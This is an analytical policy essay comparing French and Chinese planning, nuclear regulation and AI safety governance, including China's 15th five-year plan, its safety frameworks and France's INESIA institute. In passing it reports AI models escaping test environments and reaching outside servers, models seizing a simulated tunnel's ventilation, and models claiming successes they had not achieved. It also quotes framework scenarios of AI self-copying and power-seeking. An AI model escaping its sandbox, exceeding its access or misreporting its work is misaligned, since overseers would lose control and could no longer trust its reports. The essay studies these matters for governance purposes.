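Reactor accidents are rarer than mining deaths and much harder to count. When oil prices rose sharply in 1973, France got 70 per cent of its energy from imported oil, according to *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* in Works in Progress. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government ordered 13 large reactors, the start of a much bigger programme known as the Messmer plan. The decision was separate from the five-year plans, but it fits Johnson's description of a plan-rational state.

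Of the 58 reactors France was operating in 2016, 56 were running or under construction by 1985. *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2018) gives an average building time of six years, compared with ten in the United States. France had one operator, the state electricity company EDF, while the United States had about a dozen.

Safety supervision developed within this system. In 1969 fuel melted in a reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, on the Loire. According to *Les cahiers Histoire de l'ASN #1*, a history from the present regulator (ASNR), *Le Monde* reported an "incident" and the news caused no particular reaction. In 1973 the government created a small safety inspectorate within the Ministry of Industry, which also oversaw EDF and wanted the reactors built quickly.

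Mangeon and Pallez, one of whom worked at France's nuclear safety institute, read about 300 documents from the period. They describe a "small world" of engineers who had attended the same schools and settled safety questions through discussion. The inspectorate had few staff and little technical expertise, so EDF and the atomic energy commission drafted many of the rules. France had about 30 basic safety rules by the mid-1980s, while the American regulator had published nearly 100 guides by the end of the 1970s. The ministry sent its main safety choices to EDF in unpublished letters that were not legally binding. Mangeon and Pallez attribute this partly to a wish to avoid delays and lawsuits from opponents of nuclear power.

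The informal system had real expertise, but it missed at least one important warning. In March 1980 another accident damaged fuel at Saint-Laurent, in one of the older reactors that predated the Messmer plan. Metal sheets had already torn loose in 1976 at Vandellòs in Spain, a plant that France had sold and that was an exact copy of the one at Saint-Laurent. The official investigation concluded that this incident had "escaped attention". French engineers had studied how a reactor might lose its cooling, but had not considered that a loose object could cause it.

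French nuclear safety bodies gained independence slowly. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and a series of faults at French plants in the 1990s, a member of parliament recommended in 1998 that safety experts and inspectors no longer answer to the industry's sponsors. The expert institute became independent of the atomic energy commission in 2002, and the inspectorate became an independent authority, the ASN, in 2006. The ASN later used its powers at considerable cost to EDF. In autumn 2016, for example, 21 of the 58 reactors had to stop for checks, despite worries about the winter electricity supply.

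The United States had the same conflict of interest as France until 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and separated promotion from control. A market-led government thus divided the two jobs 32 years before France did, at a time when France was speeding up construction. The American record is not simply the safer one, though, because the separation did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

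France reorganised its nuclear regulator again in 2025, merging the ASN with the expert institute IRSN. The new body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), is an independent authority with more than 2,000 staff and a board of five commissioners (ASNR, 2025). The title of the law that created it refers to the challenge of "relaunching the nuclear industry". The trade union CGT objected in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the people who assess a risk should not be controlled by those who decide what to do about it. A committee of the Assemblée nationale removed the article creating the merged body from the bill, but parliament later passed it. ASNR still does its own research. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reported in November that the authority had opened new facilities at Cadarache to study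 the safety systems of innovative and small reactors.

Britain is also revising its nuclear rules to reduce delays. A government taskforce found in November 2025 that the rules had become more burdensome than the risks justified, and ministers accepted all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Governments can therefore reshape a safety regulator in order to build faster, whether or not they have a planning tradition.

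### When there is nothing to count

China's targets worked best where officials could measure the harm often and knew how to reduce it. Shen argues that career incentives were suited to reducing sulphur dioxide because the goal and the means were clear. The gas came mostly from industry, stayed fairly close to its source, and could be removed with scrubbers. Shen expected the same incentives to be less effective against fine particles, which have many sources. Loss of control of an AI system is a harder problem still, because researchers have no comparable technology for preventing it.

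Chinese leaders also had time to learn from failure. After sulphur emissions rose and they missed their goal for 2001 to 2005, they changed the penalties and the monitoring. Five years of extra acid rain did serious damage, but they could still correct the policy in the next plan, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no opportunity to do so.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and France once tried to set a numerical limit on the risk of an accident. In 1977 the Ministry of Industry told EDF that the chance of an accident with unacceptable consequences should be no more than one in a million per reactor per year. EDF replied that using such probabilities was not well founded and in any case premature. The following year the ministry said its figures were only orders of magnitude.

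Even a firmer ministry would have struggled to check the target by counting accidents. France's present type of reactor has run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years without an accident of this kind. If the true risk were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, 100 times the 1977 limit, the chance of such a record would still be about 82 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, France would need about three million reactor-years without such an accident, which would take 58 reactors some 52,000 years.

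Nuclear engineers can partly get around this by testing pumps and valves, estimating how often each fails, and working out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Their answer may be wrong, as when French engineers overlooked the loose object, but it is based on things they can measure. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for an AI catastrophe, and a new model may behave in ways its predecessors did not.

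Officials could count AI incidents instead, including near misses. Those records would be useful, as the torn metal at Vandellòs would have been if French engineers had noticed it. But a low count might mean that developers were careful, that nobody had looked, or that companies had kept quiet. If promotions depended on the count, officials would have a reason to prefer that incidents went unreported. China's death ceilings had this problem even though a death is much harder to hide than a software failure. And if inspectors tend to overlook hazards at well-connected firms until somebody dies, they have no reason to start looking for a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

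Two practices from these records could still apply to AI. A government can require measurements that the regulated company cannot alter, and it can keep its inspectors out of the ministry that promotes the industry. China introduced such measurements for sulphur dioxide within a five-year plan. France did not separate its nuclear inspectors from the ministry promoting nuclear power until 2006, 13 years after its last plan had ended.

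## How does China's five-year plan treat AI safety?

China's fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, commits the government to managing the risks of AI throughout a system's life. It includes no target for doing so and no mention of loss of control over AI, although an official safety framework had described that risk 18 months before the legislature approved the plan.

### What the plan promises

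The main passage on AI safety is in chapter 14, which covers the rules for data and AI. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, promises a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" covering "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Lifecycle management means checking a system at every stage, from the collection of its training data to its withdrawal from use. Monitoring should detect signs of trouble, early warning should get them to someone who can act, and emergency response should limit the damage. The passage does not assign these jobs to any ministry or set a threshold for a warning, so it has nothing like the inflation indicators that Massé built into the fifth French plan.

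The same passage promises stronger systems for algorithm registration and security assessment. Companies register by filing details of their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. A security assessment examines the risks of a service, usually before the public can use it. The passage also calls for rules on how developers, operators and users should share liability.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, an ambiguity that the English translation hides. The word appears in the names of the assessments and the monitoring, and in one of the plan's core principles, coordinating development and security. The name "security assessment" alone therefore does not show whether the assessment tests for dangerous abilities or for politically forbidden answers.

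Two research commitments come closer to what AI safety researchers ask for. The plan calls for studying interpretability, which means explaining how a model arrives at its output, and for building a "comprehensive system for evaluating model capabilities". Both appear in passages mainly about better chips, software and algorithms, so the evaluations may be used as much to rank products as to detect danger.

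The plan also encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It describes the phrase as cautious because the wording implies neither a date nor confidence in a single method. The Chinese term also does not necessarily carry all the connotations of the English "AGI". Still, the plan attaches no safety condition to this exploration, such as making it depend on progress in controlling such systems.

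The plan is more practical about employment. Officials are to survey AI's effect on jobs, support firms in keeping workers, and retrain people who have to change occupations. The drafters also expect AI to create jobs. Unemployment is the only AI-related harm in the plan that is clearly linked to a main indicator, an anticipatory target of keeping the surveyed urban unemployment rate below 5.5 per cent.

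The fourteenth plan, for 2021 to 2025, contained much less on AI safety. Its drafters treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, as the newsletter AI Safety in China notes, and referred only briefly to speeding up innovation in AI safety technology. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), found 52 mentions of AI in the fifteenth plan and six in the fourteenth. AI Safety in China found 30 in the fifteenth. Neither explains its counting method, and the gap may depend on whether headings and repeated uses of the slogan "AI+" count separately. Chorzempa's comparison is still informative if he counted both plans the same way. Some of the increase was to be expected, since officials wrote the fourteenth plan before generative AI became widespread.

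Commentators have disagreed about the new plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. Shortly before the legislature approved the plan, Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on the technology. The text partly supports both views, because the drafters were enthusiastic about using AI in factories, schools and hospitals but wrote only a few words about general AI.

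### The dangers it leaves out

Chapter 14 lists data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as practices that officials will punish. AI Safety in China found no other concrete examples of AI risk in the plan's governance passages. All three are things people do with AI, not cases of a system acting against its operators' intentions, and none is likely to kill people on a large scale.

The chapters on national security and public safety cover grain stocks, oil reserves, local government debt, medicines, mining accidents and natural disasters, but they do not mention AI. They do include a promise to regulate biotechnology research strictly. AI appears in Chapter 13, which provides for its use in security work, including monitoring, early warning and "real-time response".

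The newsletter makes a fair point that general wording is sensible in a document that must stay relevant for five years. But the drafters were specific about other things, such as 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and 100 outdoor sports destinations. They were also willing to plan for an unlikely catastrophe, as a box on space exploration includes a programme to defend the Earth against asteroids.

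Engineers know roughly what asteroid defence requires. They need telescopes to find the object and a spacecraft to deflect it, and a ministry can budget for both. Nobody has an equivalent design for keeping control of a very capable AI system, so a planning official who is warned about loss of control can't tell which project to start. In Massé's terms, such a warning is hard to make "pertinent". This may be why the plan includes interpretability, which looks like an ordinary research project, but not the danger of losing control, which makes that research urgent.

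### No target for AI safety

None of the plan's 20 main indicators concerns AI safety. The eight binding ones cover:

- years of schooling
- carbon emissions per unit of GDP
- the share of non-fossil energy
- fine particles in city air
- the quality of surface water
- forest cover
- grain production capacity
- energy production capacity

The last two make up the whole category of "security and safeguards".

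The plan has an indirect target for AI's contribution to growth, which is to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The target is anticipatory, meaning non-binding. AI Safety in China reports that, at a press conference in March 2026, NDRC head Zheng Shanjie also cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Local officials can point to progress on either figure, but they have no comparable figure for safety.

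Provinces cut their sulphur dioxide emissions only after Beijing had given each of them a binding target and begun to measure the results itself. This suggests why it matters that the plan's AI safety passages include neither binding provincial targets nor measurement by Beijing. In the model of an official with two jobs, the official would get almost no reward for safety work unless it came from outside the plan.

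Beijing could base a target for AI safety on precautions rather than catastrophes. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that several departments run a joint system for AI emergencies, with regular drills. Beijing could count those drills, or the share of advanced models that outside testers examine before release. Officials might then hold drills that taught nobody anything, much as power stations once switched on their scrubbers only for inspectors, but they would at least need someone in charge and a procedure to rehearse.

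### From a speech to an enforceable rule

The formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response in chapter 14 came from the Party leadership. AI Safety in China found that it closely mirrors remarks Xi Jinping made in April 2025, when he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the head of the Party. The drafters put these three measures in a framework of lifecycle management.

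At a briefing in October 2025, before the plan was finished, the science minister, Yin Hejun, promised better laws, ethical standards and oversight for AI, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. When the draft plan came out the following March, The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that details of the refined rules were still undisclosed.

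The NDRC's annual report, published at the same time, called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, and for progress on legislation. The previous year's report mentioned only integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. The premier's work report also mentioned "improving AI governance" for the first time.

In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that under the guidelines developers should get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. This turned the general formula into a set of abilities that an engineer could test. The guidelines also recommend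 that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

| Date | Step | Content | Can it create a penalty for a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi's Politburo session | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | The same formula, within lifecycle risk management | No |
| March 2026 | NDRC annual report | Faster work on a framework to control AI safety risks | No |
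| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | No |
| Mostly before the plan | Formal ministry rules | Registration, security assessment and labelling | Yes |

The last column follows from China's Administrative Penalty Law, which allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to create penalties, not speeches, plans, work reports or guidelines. The formula therefore becomes enforceable when the legislature or a ministry writes part of it into a law or formal rule.

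Some such rules already existed. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require certain public services to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, which helps people recognise deepfakes. The plan mostly promises to strengthen existing rules. The strongest of these deal with the kinds of abuse the plan names, while the expectations about agents that escape control have less legal force.

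Most technical standards are voluntary, but regulators can use them as a benchmark when they assess a product. A commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes Chinese AI governance in tiers, with standards and ethical guidelines in the middle and registration and assessments at the bottom. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which is much weaker than requiring them. Companies may follow voluntary standards and guidelines anyway, because they need the regulator's goodwill when they register a service.

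The plan also proposes "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, including AI-controlled robots. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that regulators using this approach let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. Zhang thinks this permissiveness helped China's internet companies grow, but she adds that sudden interventions can frighten investors. The approach suits reversible harms that start small, but it is poorly suited to loss of control if the first unmistakable sign is an irreversible accident. Regulators could avoid this problem by choosing an earlier trigger, such as a model's escape from a test environment.

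### Where officials describe loss of control

The most explicit official accounts of the danger come from outside the planning system. In September 2024 TC260, a national standards committee guided by China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), published a safety framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* distinguishes risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from its use. It includes a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. According to The Straits Times, the committee said only that it could not rule this out.

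According to Lin (2025) in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, government drafters worked with research organisations and leading companies on the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out on 15 September 2025. Framework 2.0 describes a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence followed by a search for resources and power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

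Timing cannot explain why the five-year plan omits the scenario. The first framework was already public when work on the Party's recommendations for the plan began in January 2025. The second came out about six months before the legislature approved the plan. The Star reports that Premier Li Qiang was still collecting opinions on the draft in February 2026. The drafters included monitoring and emergency response but not the scenario, which is the most extreme reason for having them.

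Xi was more direct after the plan took effect. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also repeated the formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added an aim missing from chapter 14, that AI should always remain under human control. The quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from superhuman AI. The memo collects statements that suggest China is willing to cooperate, so it is better evidence of what Chinese leaders have said than of what they usually stress.

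A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) about an incident at OpenAI. Two of the company's models had broken out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong blamed the American approach, arguing that a country that lets the market guide AI and pays little attention to safety is very likely to lose control of the technology.

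This is close to the claim that planning makes a government more careful, but the case does not prove it. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so a developer in a planning state had run into much the same problem.

Other senior officials worry more about what people might do with AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. Human extinction was not among them. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen's main concern was social instability caused by deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyber threats. Chen also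 warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. These priorities are closer to the plan's list of abuses than to the safety frameworks.

The strongest warning appeared in an essay on global AI governance in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, though some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely. The journal's website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November, in an extract titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", so its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

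Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) quotes this judgement but cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slower development.

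The essay's proposals are also milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan recommends giving industry reasonable room to experiment and setting red lines, but does not say where those lines should be. The essay suggests that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust between rival governments, but would postpone cooperation on the danger to human survival.

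### Who put the danger on the agenda?

Scientists were among the first to publicly raise the risk of losing control of AI. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese diplomats were therefore discussing loss of control at least a year before the cyberspace regulator's first framework appeared.

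Zeng also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing research institutions and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its other leaders include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy. According to MIRI, Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and drew attention to existential risks.

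These scientists have access to official media. In January 2026, two months before the legislature approved the plan, the *People's Daily* published a conversation with Zeng about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July it interviewed Xue about the risks of AI, and Pekingnology (2026) later translated the interview. The Party controls the newspaper, so the interviews show that its leaders were willing to let the public hear such views, but not that the scientists changed policy.

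During the legislative session that approved the plan, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Qi and two other delegates recommended using AI for cyber defence. A security company would profit from that remedy, so his warning is weaker evidence of independent concern, though it may still be right.

The NDRC's 2026 report was more specific than the previous year's, but it came after Xi's Politburo session and both versions of the safety framework. In the published record, scientists and diplomats raised the danger of losing control over AI, the cyberspace regulator wrote it into a framework, and Xi gave the issue political authority. The NDRC's planners then spread Xi's general formula to every ministry but left out the scenario of AI escaping control.

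In 2017 the government issued a separate AI development plan, which called for China to be able to assess and control AI security risks by 2025. Planners had therefore anticipated a need for safety work years before ChatGPT. But that goal was general, and planners still did not include loss of control in the five-year plan nine years later.

The order of publication is also imperfect evidence of influence. Chinese leaders may have discussed catastrophic risk privately long before Xi spoke about it in Shanghai, and the regulator almost certainly needed political approval to publish its frameworks. Some of the evidence of AI's risks came from abroad. Zhong learned of the escaped models from OpenAI's disclosure, and the commentary also cites warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer based in Canada. This fits Hayek's expectation that people close to the machines notice problems first, whatever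 economic system their government prefers.

China's state thus recognised the risk of losing control of AI fairly early, but its planning process does not seem to have been the reason. The plan could still affect what happens next, because ministries and provinces consult it when deciding where to put staff and money. A funded testing programme, or a named office with the authority to respond when a model escapes its operators' control, would be better evidence that planners were addressing the risk.

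## Has France's planning tradition shaped its AI strategy?

France has had an office to test advanced AI models since early 2025, whereas China's plan does not name one. The bodies that succeeded Monnet's planning commission neither belong to the French office nor supervise it. They have written about AI since 2017, mostly about its effects on work, but the President, ministers and specially appointed experts have made France's AI policy.

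### Who wrote the strategy

France's state planners were involved in its AI strategy from the start. In January 2017, a few months before François Hollande left the presidency, two junior ministers launched a consultation called France IA. France Stratégie, as the main planning body was then known, co-led one of its working groups with the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy. The two bodies published their report, *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, that March. After elections that spring, a new government started over on the strategy.

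Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave the new job to Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician who had just entered parliament. Villani's report of March 2018 recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, and called for research into how opaque algorithms reach their results. President Macron announced a national strategy the same month. At a later hearing of parliament's technology office, published by the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker credited Villani with the first version of the national strategy and did not mention France IA. France Stratégie's contribution in 2018 was another report on AI and work, for the labour and digital ministers.

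In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed a commission of 15 people to revise the strategy. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation and growth. The members included:

- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta
- Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google
- Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral
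- Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it
- Luc Julia, chief scientist at Renault
- Franca Salis-Madinier, an official of the trade union CFDT

The others were mostly researchers, lawyers and executives. Nobody represented the planning body.

The AI Commission's mix of members somewhat resembled that of Monnet's modernisation commissions, but those belonged to a standing body that had public investment behind it and could follow up their work. The AI Commission wrote one report, which it gave to Macron in March 2024. It also had only one trade unionist, and at least four of its members worked for AI developers or had a financial interest in one, so the closeness to industry that worried Lutz and Allais can evidently arise without a plan.

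### The Commission on human extinction

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) opens with a chapter on "dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In one heading, the Commission asked whether people should prepare for an AI smarter than they are. In the executive summary, it wrote that, contrary to some people's horror scenarios, "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It then listed harms it considered real, such as the reproduction of stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks and disinformation. It used the phrase "systemic risk", but its main example was the concentration of AI in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals.

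The Commission worried most that France would fall behind. It warned that the country must rise to the challenge of AI "or risk losing control of our future", meaning that it would depend on American and Chinese technology. AI safety researchers use almost the same words to describe a system that its operators can no longer stop. The Commission also partly blamed France's weak record in innovation on the country's "collective aversion to risk". It proposed €5 billion a year in public spending for five years, and estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to GDP after ten years.

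Several members gave reasons for doubting the catastrophic scenarios. LeCun argued that language models learn from text, have little grasp of the physical world and cannot plan. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were less intelligent than a cat. He also thought people who feared domination by machines confused intelligence with a desire for power, which evolution gave to some animals but engineers need not build into software. He often compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers could only make safe as they developed it. Julia wrote a book whose title translates as "artificial intelligence does not exist", in which he treated AI as tools that people control. Mensch told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence resembled a belief in God, which he did not share.

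LeCun's argument about planning applied to the models of the time. The OpenAI models that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 could not have done so without some planning. The escape is weaker evidence against his argument about motives, since nobody has shown that the models wanted power. But that argument may be less reassuring than it seems, because the models apparently got around their restrictions in pursuit of an ordinary goal. The jet-engine comparison works only if engineers can study a crash and build a better engine, which a true catastrophe might not allow.

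Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, took the other side. In May 2023 both signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio then led an international scientific report on AI safety. Its interim version, published two months after the French report, recorded that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The government could have appointed someone from either side, but the best-known AI researcher it chose was a prominent sceptic.

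The Commission's sentence about the end of humanity also applies only to the systems of early 2024, whereas Hinton and Bengio were mainly worried about later ones. Massé's method would have covered those later systems, even if the planners thought the danger improbable. The Commission did recommend "ongoing and ambitious forward-looking work" on AI, but its aim was to anticipate AI's effects on society and prepare for the changes.

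It also recommended that France build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems, and the government set up a national institute ten months later. The body that made this recommendation had dismissed talk of extinction, but people worried about extinction also want that capacity. What a government writes about catastrophe is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will do.

### An audit of French foresight

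The best evidence on whether the French state anticipated the development of AI is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes. The auditors examined about twenty public bodies, interviewed some fifty people, and concluded that on the eve of ChatGPT's release the state had not anticipated generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound).

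The French government announced the second phase of its strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy, in November 2021, 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT. Signs of the rise of large language models were visible in France too, where an international group of researchers trained a large open model called BLOOM on a public supercomputer in 2022. As Hayek would have expected, the people working most closely with the technology recognized this change before the government did.

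The second phase also began without a prior evaluation of the first. The Cour published its own evaluation of the first phase's research and higher education programmes in April 2023, 17 months after the government announced the second. An old-style five-year plan would at least have had an end date, and preparing a new plan would have obliged someone to review the old one.

The state then had to change its priorities mid-programme. It moved money to generative AI just as pressure on the public finances was growing, and eventually budgeted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, with six months left, the programmes had used 35 per cent of this money. The auditors blamed the slow start of most of the schemes. They also found the strategy's governance complex, as it had been in the first phase, when the state spent €1.3 billion without fully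 tracking it.

The change of direction brought some results. France had one company working on generative models at the beginning of 2023 and about ten within months. The Cour gave the second phase part of the credit. Private money and foreign laboratories also mattered. Mistral's three founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta, and American investors led its first funding round. The episode only partly fits Johnson's account of plan-rational states as slow to notice and then quick to act, because acting quickly includes paying out the money, and the French state had mostly not done that.

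Few other governments foresaw the commercial boom in language models, and missing it is a different failure from missing a catastrophic danger. But most worries about AI-assisted attacks and loss of control now concern these same models, and officials who did not expect them to become powerful could hardly have prepared for their risks.

The auditors named five critical challenges that French policy had neglected: training and the labour market, adoption by companies, data, computer components, and the use of AI in public administration. Catastrophic risk was not on the list, and the auditors placed trust and security among the successes to build on.

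### From the Paris summit to the Paris Call

When France hosted an international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, it put safety lower on the agenda than earlier hosts had. Britain had called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, but the French organisers called theirs the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI.

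Bengio's team had published the full version of its safety report at the end of January, in time for the meeting. At the previous summit, in Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks by the Paris meeting. The declaration that about 60 governments signed in Paris briefly covers trust and safety, praising the earlier summits and noting the companies' voluntary commitments, but it adds no new commitments on dangerous models. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the text did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

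People judged the summit by what they had wanted from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity because the discussions had not kept up with the speed of the technology or its security risks. The Cour des comptes called it a success because it had confirmed France's standing in international negotiations over AI.

By the autumn of 2026 Macron was treating AI as a security problem. On 14 October he devoted a meeting of the defence council to it, which Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, describes as putting AI on a level with nuclear weapons and space. On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers to agree on a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing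 their risks. Macron said they had also agreed to share warnings about serious incidents and to make developers more accountable.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed Macron's Paris Call, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on a shared limit to the risk they would accept. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, objected that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement.

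Without that limit, the most optimistic developer effectively decides for everyone, as in the earlier example of five firms judging separately. The companies' promises include nothing like Massé's warning indicators, so no test result would oblige them to stop.

Macron's change of emphasis came after several widely reported incidents, and after the UN Security Council discussed AI in September. It looks more like a response to events than the product of long-range study. It would also fit the prediction that an official view changes late and then suddenly, though politicians in any system may change their minds in response to news.

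### INESIA

The national institute is called the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA. The government announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit and about 15 months after the British and American governments had announced theirs. It did not create a new legal entity. INESIA is a joint undertaking of four existing public bodies:

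- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the computer science research institute
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who support regulators of digital platforms

The researchers and engineers come from these bodies, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. Two offices steer the work: the Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's department for supporting business.

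This arrangement partly resembles early French nuclear safety, because the DGE helps steer the evaluation of a technology that it also helps companies develop. The conflict of interest is milder than the nuclear one, because a security office shares control and INESIA evaluates models but does not license them. Because it does not license models, INESIA also cannot block the release of one it considers dangerous.

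INESIA works on cyberattacks, AI agents, the manipulation of information, and sensitive knowledge that models might reveal about biology and chemistry. Misuse of that knowledge could cause mass deaths, so French officials have assigned staff to at least one kind of catastrophic AI risk. The research on agents comes closest to covering loss of control, which has no heading of its own, but ANSSI says all this work is meant to adapt the state's response to national security threats.

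INESIA took part in joint tests with foreign institutes in 2025 and presented its own work at a public meeting on 7 December 2026, almost two years after its creation. The main product was a technical report on cybersecurity by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the publication of this work as France's attempt to gain influence over AI safety while it is far behind the United States and China in building models.

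Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, reports that AI models given realistic tasks by evaluators took control of the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel. Other tests involved a forged signature and flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The models also claimed successes they had not achieved. An evaluator who relied on a model's own account would overestimate its abilities, and might also miss actions it had not reported. Beijing had a comparable problem when provinces estimated their own sulphur emissions.

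More money is going into the science of such tests. In autumn 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is about one-eightieth of what the state had planned to spend on the whole second phase of its AI strategy. For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its evaluation methods, develop French expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and follow the diagnosis of incidents.

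### What comes from Brussels

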